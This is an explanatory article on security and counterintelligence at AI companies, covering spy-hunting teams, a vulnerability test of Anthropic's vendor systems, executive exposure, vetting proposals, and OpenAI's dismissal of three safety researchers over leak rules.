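Hiring counts do not measure how well a company is protected. A company that hires 33 investigators but lets every engineer copy its model weights is in more danger than one that hires three and restricts the weights to ten people. Outsiders also cannot judge the investigators by the number of spies they catch, because a company that has caught none may have no spies or may have missed them.

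Security can depend heavily on things that an investigator who is good at interviews can do little about, as a test at Anthropic showed. Cathedral, a security company founded by four former members of Elon Musk's government-efficiency group DOGE, took part in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities. It attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems. Its AI agent reached meeting notes, employees' pay and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in under 12 hours, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic said that the test affected "limited" systems and did not reach model weights or code.

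OpenAI's discovery of the recorder is a better result, because staff found it about two days after someone installed it. The Justice Department doesn't say whether they were security staff. If the audio files on Alfozan's computer turn out to be recordings of OpenAI meetings, the company found this device quickly but missed a good deal of earlier recording.

Security teams have the most trouble protecting their own bosses. A recruiter of corporate security staff told 虎嗅网's readers that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former head of security, said that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk that a spy could get close to an executive. He said people hear the James Bond theme when the subject comes up and stop taking it seriously. His 90 percent is probably an impression from experience, since 虎嗅网 mentions no survey. But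 the problem he describes is easy to believe, because an investigator can question a junior engineer about a new girlfriend as a normal part of the job, while asking the chief executive the same question could end the investigator's career.

Nvidia, for example, had hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026 by the time the affair became public. It was also paying for bodyguards, but they protect against attackers and have no reason to prevent a dinner. The New York Times reports that some AI companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. That rule would be unfair to single men, and it would not have applied to Huang, who is married.

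Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, said that an approach to a target develops gradually, through conferences, business introductions, drinks or even dating apps. The remedy is therefore to teach people the warning signs before they meet anyone suspicious. Training doesn't require anyone to have a veto over a chief executive's relationships, because an executive who recognises the pattern can end the relationship. It doesn't help if the executive chooses to continue anyway.

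Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, proposed stricter vetting at companies whose work affects national security. In his view, they should examine applicants' backgrounds, finances, social connections and social-media accounts, use lie detectors where necessary, and check employees' finances regularly after they join. Financial checks seem sensible for the few people who can copy model weights, because debt is a common way to put pressure on someone.

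Lie detectors are a much worse idea. A 1988 federal law bars most private US employers from requiring lie detector tests, and the tests would produce many false alarms. If five of Anthropic's 5,300 employees secretly worked for outsiders, and a test caught four of them but wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else, the company would have about 534 suspects, 530 of them innocent.

Requiring executives to report close foreign contacts would probably be more useful. US officials with security clearances already have to do this. The reports would have to go to the board, because a chief executive can overrule any employee who receives them. Even a board may find it hard to act, as Nvidia's did when it took Huang back less than two weeks after he left. Eichensehr and Deeks want Congress to find out whether other important companies are equally exposed and to press both the companies and the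 government to improve their defences.

### The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Teams that look for spies usually look for leaks too, and some staff fear that this scrutiny will stop them from speaking openly. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers who it said had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later called their conduct a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety.

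虎嗅网, citing foreign media, reported that OpenAI's security team looked through the three researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal. The messages no longer existed. All three denied leaking anything. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for breaking clear rules and "not for raising safety concerns".

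Without the messages, outsiders can't tell who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to avoid leaving a record of private conversations. OpenAI may have had other evidence that it did not publish. The announcement came a day after staff found the recorder in the conference room, but none of these reports connects the two events, and the leak investigation had probably begun earlier.

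*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees and said sudden dismissals were destroying a culture of openness that OpenAI had once valued. They have an interest in presenting the case this way, but the worry is reasonable whether or not they broke the rules. Safety researchers often need to compare notes with people at other organisations. If they can't tell which conversations might get them fired, careful researchers will stop having them.

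OpenAI had faced a similar dispute after it dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 for leaking information. He believed the decision was politically motivated. He had also warned the board about foreign spies, so his dismissal could discourage others at the company from raising the same concern.

This fear could also make spies harder to catch. Google learned about the woman at the gym only because an engineer felt uneasy and told the security team. Someone in his position at another company might keep quiet if he thought the same team would then search his phone and find messages to a journalist or an old colleague. Companies could reduce this risk by promising not to use such reports in leak investigations, though staff would have to believe the promise.
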